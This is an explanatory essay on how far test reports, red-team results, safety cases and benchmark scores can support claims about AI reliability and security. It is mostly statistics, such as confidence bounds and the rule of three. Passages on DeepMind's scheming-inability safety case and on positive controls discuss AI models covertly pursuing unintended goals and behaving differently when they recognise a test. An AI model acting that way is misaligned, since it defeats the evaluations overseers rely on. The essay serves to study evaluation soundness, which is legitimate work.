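# Reliability and security test reports as evidence for claims about AI systems

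## What a test report is asked to prove

A test report gives the procedure, conditions and results of tests on a named AI system. Developers publish test reports when they release a model, vendors pass them to customers, and auditors, regulators and sometimes judges read them later. These readers mostly want the results as evidence for a *claim*, a statement about the system such as "wrong in under 1% of cases". Such a claim nearly always covers more than the tests did. The testers tried a limited number of cases on a past date, with the system set up in one way, but the customer wants to know how the system it is about to buy will handle next month's cases.

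Two typical claims are "97% accurate" and "no successful attacks in testing". Suppose a vendor makes both about a program that screens a company's incoming invoices for fraud. The 97% figure alone doesn't show which version of the program the vendor tested or whether the vendor has changed it since. It also doesn't show which invoices the vendor used, or whether they were clean digital files or phone photos of creased paper. Finally, it combines all types of error. If three invoices in a hundred are fraudulent, a program that approves every invoice is 97% accurate but catches no fraud.

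"No successful attacks in testing" has the same gaps and a few others. A team with one afternoon and a team with three months can both truthfully report that they found nothing. Readers need to know who attacked, how many tries they had, what counted as success, and whether the system had the same safeguards customers will get. They also need to know whether the result comes from the first round of testing or the round after repairs.

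ChatGPT agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. According to *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI reported that the training meant to stop dangerous answers averted bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and 97% on another. Quoting only the higher number would be accurate but would omit the weaker result. Outside red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses) also found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed. According to the post, it was then unclear how hard the next vulnerability would be to find, because the red teams had tested the system before the fixes.

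A public document cannot reproduce a developer's whole internal record, so some detail is always lost. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives an example from the system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI tested how well the model persuades people, using thresholds it had fixed in advance. Voice was rated low risk and text "marginally" crossed into medium, but the card's headline was "Medium". The card includes these qualifications, and Samadi does not accuse OpenAI of misreporting, but worries that people repeat the label without them. According to Samadi, readers can check a claim like this only if they can find out what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, which threshold rule it applied, whether safeguards were on, what adversary it assumed and what uncertainty remained.

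### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in a defined set that the system gets right. *Reliability* is how dependably the system performs its task over repeated use under stated conditions. *Robustness* is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, and *security* is resistance to people trying to make the system fail or misbehave.

The invoice screener can be accurate and still lack each of the other properties. Two versions of it could both be 97% accurate on the same hundred invoices. The steady version misjudges the same three invoices every time, while the erratic version has an independent 3% chance of misjudging any invoice on any pass. One pass through the set gives about the same score for both. After ten passes, the steady version has judged 97 invoices correctly every time, and the erratic version only about 74, since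 0.97 to the tenth power is roughly 0.74. The erratic version is therefore just as accurate but much less reliable. A buyer could remove most of its errors by running it several times and taking the majority verdict, but repetition would not correct the steady version's three errors.

Suppose the company keeps the steady version and takes on suppliers whose invoices have an unfamiliar layout. If accuracy drops to 80%, the program was accurate and reliable but not robust. Security differs from robustness because a fraudster deliberately looks for changes the program cannot handle. A program that handles 99 out of 100 kinds of altered invoice would earn an excellent robustness score, but the fraudster needs only the hundredth kind. Even a high average over changes that nobody chose with bad intent is therefore poor evidence of security.

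### Claim, argument and evidence

Industries in which failures kill people have a form of document for connecting test results to claims. A *safety case* is a written, step-by-step argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, together with the evidence for each step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction in the United Kingdom to the nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

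- the objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough;
- the arguments that it meets them;
- the evidence that the arguments are true;
- the scope within which all of this holds.

The objective has to concern an outcome, such as the system being safe enough, rather than the developer's process. A developer can test a system with the best available techniques and the system may still not be safe enough. Reviewers also treat the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

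In this scheme evaluation reports and red-team reports count as evidence, and evidence still needs an argument to explain why it bears on the claim and why there is enough of it. How much work the argument may have to do is clear from the illustration that Buhl and colleagues sketch. They set the limit of acceptable risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Nobody can run a system for ten million years to see. The sketch therefore argues indirectly, that the system lacks the capabilities it would need to cause such an event, and it is the *lack of capability* that the tests address. (The sketch shows only the form; Buhl and colleagues do not vouch for its soundness.)

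Google DeepMind published an argument of this type, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to do such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It then cited evaluations on proxy tasks as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the document. They praised its unusually explicit reasoning, but found that it never defined "severe harm". Before they could start, they had to adopt their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single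 incident.

The reviewers' sharpest objection is that if ordinary employees under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, a model might not need exceptional stealth to do the same. They gave two examples. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, a faulty software deployment sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, and both cases were accidents, so they are only loosely relevant to deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike case still casts doubt on the premise that normal oversight prevents severe harm, so the claim would be in doubt even if the proxy tasks were perfect.

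Feakins and colleagues see the opposite fault in other AI safety cases, where the argument is missing. One published framework puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. They object more broadly to cases that call a system safe because its developer tested it and could not find problems. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are one step among many. This seriously limits what a buyer can conclude from a test report that comes with no account of how the vendor built the system.

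Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate case is hard to write and review, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works. Safety cases for AI are also still largely a plan. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, describes them as "an aspirational north star". Readers of a test report will therefore often have to supply the argument themselves.

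### Three inferences from test to use

For any system and any test, that argument needs three inferences: from the sample to all cases of the same kind, from test cases to cases that arise in use, and from the system tested to the system deployed.

Suppose the vendor tested the screener on 1,000 invoices from a client's archive of 200,000. If it drew them at random, it can use statistics to estimate a range for the score on the whole archive, whose width depends on the number of invoices tested. If somebody first removed the illegible ones, the result holds only for legible invoices. Financial auditors face the same limit. ACCA's *Exploring the relevance and reliability of evidence*, a guide from the accountants' professional body, describes audit evidence as persuasive rather than conclusive because the auditor does not test everything.

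But the client will use the program to screen next year's invoices rather than its archive, and nobody can draw a random sample from next year's invoices. To apply the test score to them, the vendor needs a *linking assumption*, the assumption that results on test cases also hold for cases in use. Here the vendor must assume that next year's suppliers, layouts and frauds will resemble the old ones in whatever respects affect the program, and the test cannot confirm that. (The test must also have measured the property in its title, which is a question of construct validity.) The linking assumption is even harder to defend for general-purpose AI models, which people use for almost anything. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research called it "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings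 of the test. Nevertheless, he thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce ranked evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety.

The last inference concerns the system itself. An AI product consists of a model plus prompts, tools, settings and safeguards, and a test of one configuration may reveal little about another. Bogen (2025) argues in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that testing a model in isolation gives an incomplete picture, because the model interacts with the other parts of a consumer product. But Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each widening of scope, from model to system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the result. If a developer reports only results with the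 safeguards on, Samadi notes, readers may credit the model with safety that belongs partly to the system around it, and a customer who then runs the model without those safeguards has no evidence that it is safe.

The outside reviewers of the Gemini safety case could not confidently make this last inference because the document did not define the system or the deployment it covered. "AI model" could have meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also asked how long the case would remain valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so as a developer improves its product, its safety case becomes less likely to hold. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour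 would invalidate it.

### Enough evidence, and the right evidence

Financial auditors have settled terms for judging evidence that also work well for test reports. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023), the Irish edition published by the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA), defines *sufficiency* as the measure of the quantity of evidence and *appropriateness* as the measure of its quality, meaning its relevance and its reliability in supporting the conclusion. Reliability here means roughly the trustworthiness of the evidence, not the dependability of the AI system.

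The questions interact. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and can accept less when its quality is better, but the standard says that more evidence may not compensate for poor quality. For example, testing the screener on all 200,000 archived invoices would establish its accuracy on the archive, but would not show how it handles a new kind of fraud. More evidence strengthens the inference from the sample, while the other two inferences depend on whether the evidence is relevant.

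The standard requires auditors to evaluate whether information produced by the audited company is reliable enough for their purpose. This may include obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judging whether it is sufficiently precise and detailed. A developer's own test report is information of this kind. Asking the company questions is not ordinarily enough to show that there is no material error. Corroboration from an independent source can add assurance, and if two sources disagree, the auditor must work out what further checks would resolve the matter. A refusal to provide something the auditor requested also counts as evidence. Samadi, in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, advises readers of AI documents to grade the document separately from the evidence, because a well-organised report can rest on material that outsiders cannot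 inspect.

ISA 500 was written for financial statements and applies imperfectly to AI test reports. A financial auditor examines a past year whose transactions are already in the records, while most claims about AI systems concern the future. The standard is also being revised. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a draft from IAASB, the board that sets the international standards, would strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The draft is open for comment until 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027.

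Developers and vendors support their claims with several kinds of evidence. The most familiar is the score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers may also run the same task many times, or alter the inputs to see whether the answers change. Security evidence includes red-team reports and *penetration tests*, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. In trials, testers observe people working with a system under controlled conditions, while field records describe what happened after deployment. These names can mean different things. Bogen found that some people use "red teaming" for an open-ended search for unforeseen risks and others for a narrow check of one specific attack, and that "audit" covers just as wide a range. A reader therefore has to go by what the testers did rather than what they called it.

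## What a number of trials can prove

Statistics can handle the step from a sample to all cases of the same kind. Suppose the vendor of the invoice screener draws 1,000 invoices at random from its client's archive, and the program judges 970 of them correctly. Another random thousand would probably have given a slightly different score, so 97% is only an estimate of the program's accuracy on the whole archive. A *confidence interval* puts a range around the estimate. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

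score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n),

where n is the number of trials. For 970 out of 1,000 the interval runs from about 96% to 98%. For 97 out of 100 the formula gives an upper end above 100%, so testers need an exact method such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%. Because n is under a square root, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many trials.

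If testers drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The 95% therefore describes the method and not any single interval, which either contains the true accuracy or doesn't.

### Zero failures

The approximation breaks down when a test produces no failures at all. With a score of 100% the width comes out as zero, as though ten clean trials proved perfection. A better approach is to work out how high the failure rate could be before a clean run becomes implausible. If a system fails on a share p of cases, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

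(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of tests of n trials. The *upper bound*, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

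This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stated it for samples larger than 30 and advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no recorded complications. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Some reports instead use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n for zero failures, so anyone comparing two bounds should check which version each report used.

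### Common and rare harms

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which someone sends a model harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security vendor, and so has a professional interest in the subject. But the mathematics is standard, as Kaur says, and anyone with a calculator can check it.

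AdvBench, a public benchmark of this type, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a month could give more than 5,000 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of a perfect score, and a model with a true rate of 1 in 100 has a 0.5% chance. To keep the chance of a perfect score below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1 in 100 and 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000.

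Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs. Suppose the reader thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts has a probability of 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower one, so the reader should then favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is the most likely outcome at both, with probabilities of 59% and 77%, so it shifts the odds only from even to 1.3 to 1.

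The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's name for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. In a test made of a fixed list of prompts, the clean run sets the ceiling for evidence of safety, because no other result argues as strongly for the lower rate. Kaur's figures for the number of clean, independent trials that different claims require are as follows:

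| What the clean result has to achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a system with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

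The rows on odds compare the rate at the head of the column with half that rate, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. Comparing it with a system that never fails would take about half as many trials. Either way, each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many trials. In the half-rate comparison, a perfect score on 100,000 prompts shifts the odds less than twofold for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers who suspect a catastrophic harm is that rare should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is that rare, since nobody has measured most of these rates.

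The required shift in the odds depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Starting from even odds, this regulator needs a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 prompts if the worrying rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur finds that, for 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both runs are evidence for a rate below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so the comparison doesn't show that a good result can outweigh a bad one. When the suspected rate is 1 in 10,000, one harmful answer does count against the model, and it provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean run. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable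 of giving it, which no number of clean runs could disprove.

Showing that a new version is safer takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A test large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% can therefore be much too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

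### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but the people who write benchmarks often produce many prompts from one template by changing a few words. If a model refuses one prompt in such a family, it will probably refuse the others too, so the tenth prompt adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

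1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results within a template agree. If ρ is 0, the template makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all the prompts from one template give the same result and count as a single trial. With 10 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The tester divides the number of prompts by it, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1%. With 25 prompts per template they are worth about 153. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a model of the dependence itself for the bound that a developer publishes.

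It can be hard to tell what a report counts as a trial. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. If each prompt is one trial, the 95% interval for the share of troublesome prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of these were harmful. The share of harmful responses is therefore missing, though it matters most to users because they receive individual responses. The card also reported that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

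When an expert attacks a model by hand, sending a hundred messages and adapting each to the reply before it, the whole campaign is one trial. To run a second trial, the testers have to start afresh, for example with another person who has not seen the earlier attempts. A report that counts the hundred messages as a hundred independent trials greatly overstates its evidence.

### Would the test have found the fault?

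A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found something in an unsafe system and probably not in a safe one. Kaur illustrates this with invented detection rates. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A tester trying to distinguish a harm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% would need about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses to shift the odds as much towards the lower rate.

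Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 15% of safe ones, so a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five separate failed campaigns shift them by about 7.6, still less than one failed campaign of the more discriminating kind. If both success rates were 90%, the result would prove nothing, however many campaigns the testers ran. An attack success rate means little on its own, partly because a campaign can succeed against a safe model, for example when the judge (the person, program or model that decides what counts as a success) mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

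To measure how often a test detects a real fault, testers need a *positive control*, a system they know has the fault. They put it through the same test as the system they want to assess. Suppose they plant harmful answers in a control and the judge detects only half. Zero detected harms in 520 prompts then bounds the true rate at about 1.15%, instead of the 0.57% that would apply if the judge detected every harmful answer. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the faults in them.

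A positive control must resemble the system under test. If the real system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the control will make the test look more sensitive than it is. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because testers need a model they know to be safe, and safety is usually what they are trying to establish. They can instead assume a pessimistically high false-alarm rate and accept that the clean result is weaker evidence.

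### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before chatbots existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They don't consider this excessive, because a system that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

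Testing cannot confirm a failure probability as low as one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer allowed to fail with at most that probability during a ten-hour flight. If it just meets this standard, one copy would run for about 10 billion hours on average, more than a million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

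Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about predicting reliability from a period without failures. If a tester has no prior knowledge of a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, testers must first observe a billion hours without failure. The result depends on how the tester's lack of prior knowledge is represented, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their version is rather unrealistic, but no reasonable alternative makes up a difference of several powers of ten between the hours tested and the hours predicted.

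Repairing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap either. When one command-and-control system was tested, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose more than elevenfold. Large faults appear early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT agent raise the same difficulty, because the outside red teams had tested the version before the fixes.

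Another idea is to have several imperfect programs vote on every output. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Testers also can't easily show that joint failures are rare enough. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. The same problem applies to an AI product that combines a model's own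 refusals with a separate filter. Its developer can't just multiply the two failure rates, because a request that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the filter.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive new inputs slowly but can process each one quickly, because a tester can then fit centuries of use into a feasible test. Many AI products are of this type. The screener, for example, could process a year of a client's invoices overnight. But someone also has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

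The best-known calculation of this sort is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars. It uses the American road-death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (by the rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take about 500 years.

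Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. If the fleet had no crashes, it could show in 1.6 million miles, about a month's driving, that its rate of reported crashes is no worse than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before release, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Crash records from cars already in service come too late to inform the decision to release those cars.

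*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind, including RAND's, use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is sound for small counts but barely affects the main results. Kalra and Paddock derived the 275 million miles from the exact probability of a run with no deaths, and the 11 billion miles correspond to about 100 expected deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation.

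Standards bodies have come to similar conclusions. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never credited safety software with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands. Plant designers then had to add separate safety mechanisms, so that safety did not depend on a figure nobody could verify.

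### What the tester knew beforehand

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the developer built it and how similar systems have performed. In Bayesian statistics, they express their beliefs about the failure rate before the test as a *prior*, which they then update with the results. A tester with a more favourable prior needs fewer trials.

Few people could specify a complete prior, though. An engineer might be 90% sure that a failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 but be unable to say more about it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement like this. It uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars and reports that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

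Suppose the engineer wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a failing system is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the initial odds of 9 to 1 have grown by a factor of (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ, and they reach the required 19 to 1 after 830 trials. Without a prior, the engineer would need 2,995 trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about road testing, where fairly high initial confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. But the test miles count only if the cars ran the same version of the software.

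The saving comes entirely from the prior. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 830 trials about 44% of the time, so if the engineer's initial 90% confidence was unfounded, the test may well not reveal it. If the engineer is only 50% sure at the start, the conservative method requires about 3,270 trials, more than with no prior at all. If the engineer's only belief is 90% confidence in the claim itself, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the conservative method stays at 90% however many trials succeed. The least favourable prior then puts all its weight just below and just above the limit, and systems with those two rates would pass the trials almost equally often.

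Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when trials may be correlated, good test results will eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if it was too low to begin with. In some scenarios, a run without failures also gave less confidence than a run with a few. A plausible explanation is that a run without failures may mean that the trials were all much alike, and therefore worth only a few independent ones, while scattered failures suggest that the trials varied.

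Some statisticians think this much caution is a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", so an analyst should put everything they know into the prior and report the full range of uncertainty. Cautious bounds can mislead in later calculations, and according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism builds up when an analyst combines several. Suppose the screener makes no errors on 100 invoices of each of ten equally common types. The rule of three gives a bound of 3% for each type, and averaging these gives 3% overall. But the screener has passed 1,000 trials in total, so the correct overall bound is 0.3%.

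Either way, the prior needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a tester who observes 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the tester must have believed before the test that the chance was 46%. The test added only four percentage points, so the case for the program depends almost wholly on whatever justified the 46%.

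A developer's record is one possible source for a prior. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and the tester starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1/12 chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of two pieces of software. Mathematical proofs can support a prior too, but a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its environment, which may be wrong. Gradual improvement of a trusted product can support one only if engineers understand how a change to one part affects the others. Combining these sources justifies more confidence than using one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the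 gain to be modest.

AI developers can use little on their list. No proof shows that a large language model will always refuse a dangerous request, and a new model can differ from its predecessor in ways its developer did not plan. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* acknowledges that machine learning rules out most established assurance methods, which makes evidence from operation more important. Prior knowledge could therefore save an AI developer the most testing, but it is harder to obtain than in conventional engineering. A vendor that relies on a prior to justify a small test should state the prior as openly as the test results and provide evidence for it.

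### Why more trials cannot replace the linking assumption

Even an unlimited number of independent trials, with a perfect judge, would establish only the failure rate on the mix of cases in the test. A short proof in Kaur shows that this rate implies nothing about the failure rate in use unless something connects the two. Call the mix of cases in the test Q and the mix in use P, and suppose the system always fails on one group of cases, A, and handles all others correctly. After n clean trials, the tester can conclude that A probably makes up less than 3/n of Q. But however large n is, A could be rare enough in Q to go unnoticed and still make up almost all of P, so that the system fails almost every time in use. For example, if the screener approves every phone photo of an invoice, it could pass a test on an archive of clean digital files and then catch no fraud once the client's suppliers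 switch to photos.

Kaur also looked for a gap between test and use in practice by comparing the wording of two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries, and another method gave nearly the same figures. So the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, as one would expect of collections of harmful requests. They might still be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

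A linking assumption has to limit how far use can differ from the test. It could state, for example, that no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate on the test mix, so a clean run of 520 prompts, which bounds the test rate at 0.57%, would bound the rate in use at 5.7%. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) takes a related approach to self-driving cars that move to a new area, combining new evidence with a weighted amount of the old. Both the factor of ten and the weight are judgements about how similar two settings are, and the evidence for them has to come from the new setting. Another million trials on the old cases would bring the 0.57% close to zero but could not show whether the factor should be ten or ten thousand.

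## Benchmark scores as evidence of accuracy

To produce a benchmark score, somebody chooses a property to measure, collects tasks, writes an answer key, connects the model to the tasks with particular prompts and settings, scores its output and decides which results to publish. A mistake at any of these steps can change the score, and readers who see only the score cannot detect it. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found 15 recurring faults, with at least two in every benchmark. Some of these faults moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points, though the model and the questions stayed the same.

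### What the benchmark measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers study traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Many AI benchmarks concern something equally abstract, such as "reasoning" or "safety", and a high score means little if the tasks are a poor stand-in for the property. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break construct validity into parts. For a benchmark of fraud detection in invoices, they would come to roughly this:

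- face validity: the benchmark looks, at first sight, like a test of fraud detection;
- content validity: its tasks cover every important kind of fraud, such as duplicate invoices, invented suppliers and inflated prices;
- ecological and predictive validity: the tasks resemble a screener's real work, and programs that score well go on to catch more fraud;
- convergent, discriminant and criterion validity: the scores agree with those from other tests of fraud detection, and don't agree equally well with tests of some other ability, such as reading blurred text.

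Bean and colleagues then checked how benchmark makers deal with this. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles, published in the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models. A language model, and then 29 expert reviewers, narrowed the results to 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Most of these articles (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a correct database query. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were lenient and counted authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than a third compared the benchmark with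 a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate. One reviewer coded each article, and in a sample of 46 that two reviewers coded, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

A benchmark can be valid for one claim but not for a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, a generally valid test of how well a model solves such problems. They are more cautious about reading its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well.

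The cybersecurity benchmarks have a similar problem. In four of the eight, more than 95% of the questions test whether a model can recall facts, so a high score is poor evidence that it can analyse an attack. Berriche and colleagues also found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in the ten models' scores across 23 tasks. Tasks with names such as "attacker attribution" and "vulnerability scoring" therefore mostly separated strong models from weak ones, and a vendor can't treat a high score on one of them as proof of a distinct skill. (The ten models ranged from small free ones to GPT-5.4, which probably explains much of the pattern. More evenly matched models might differ in finer ways.)

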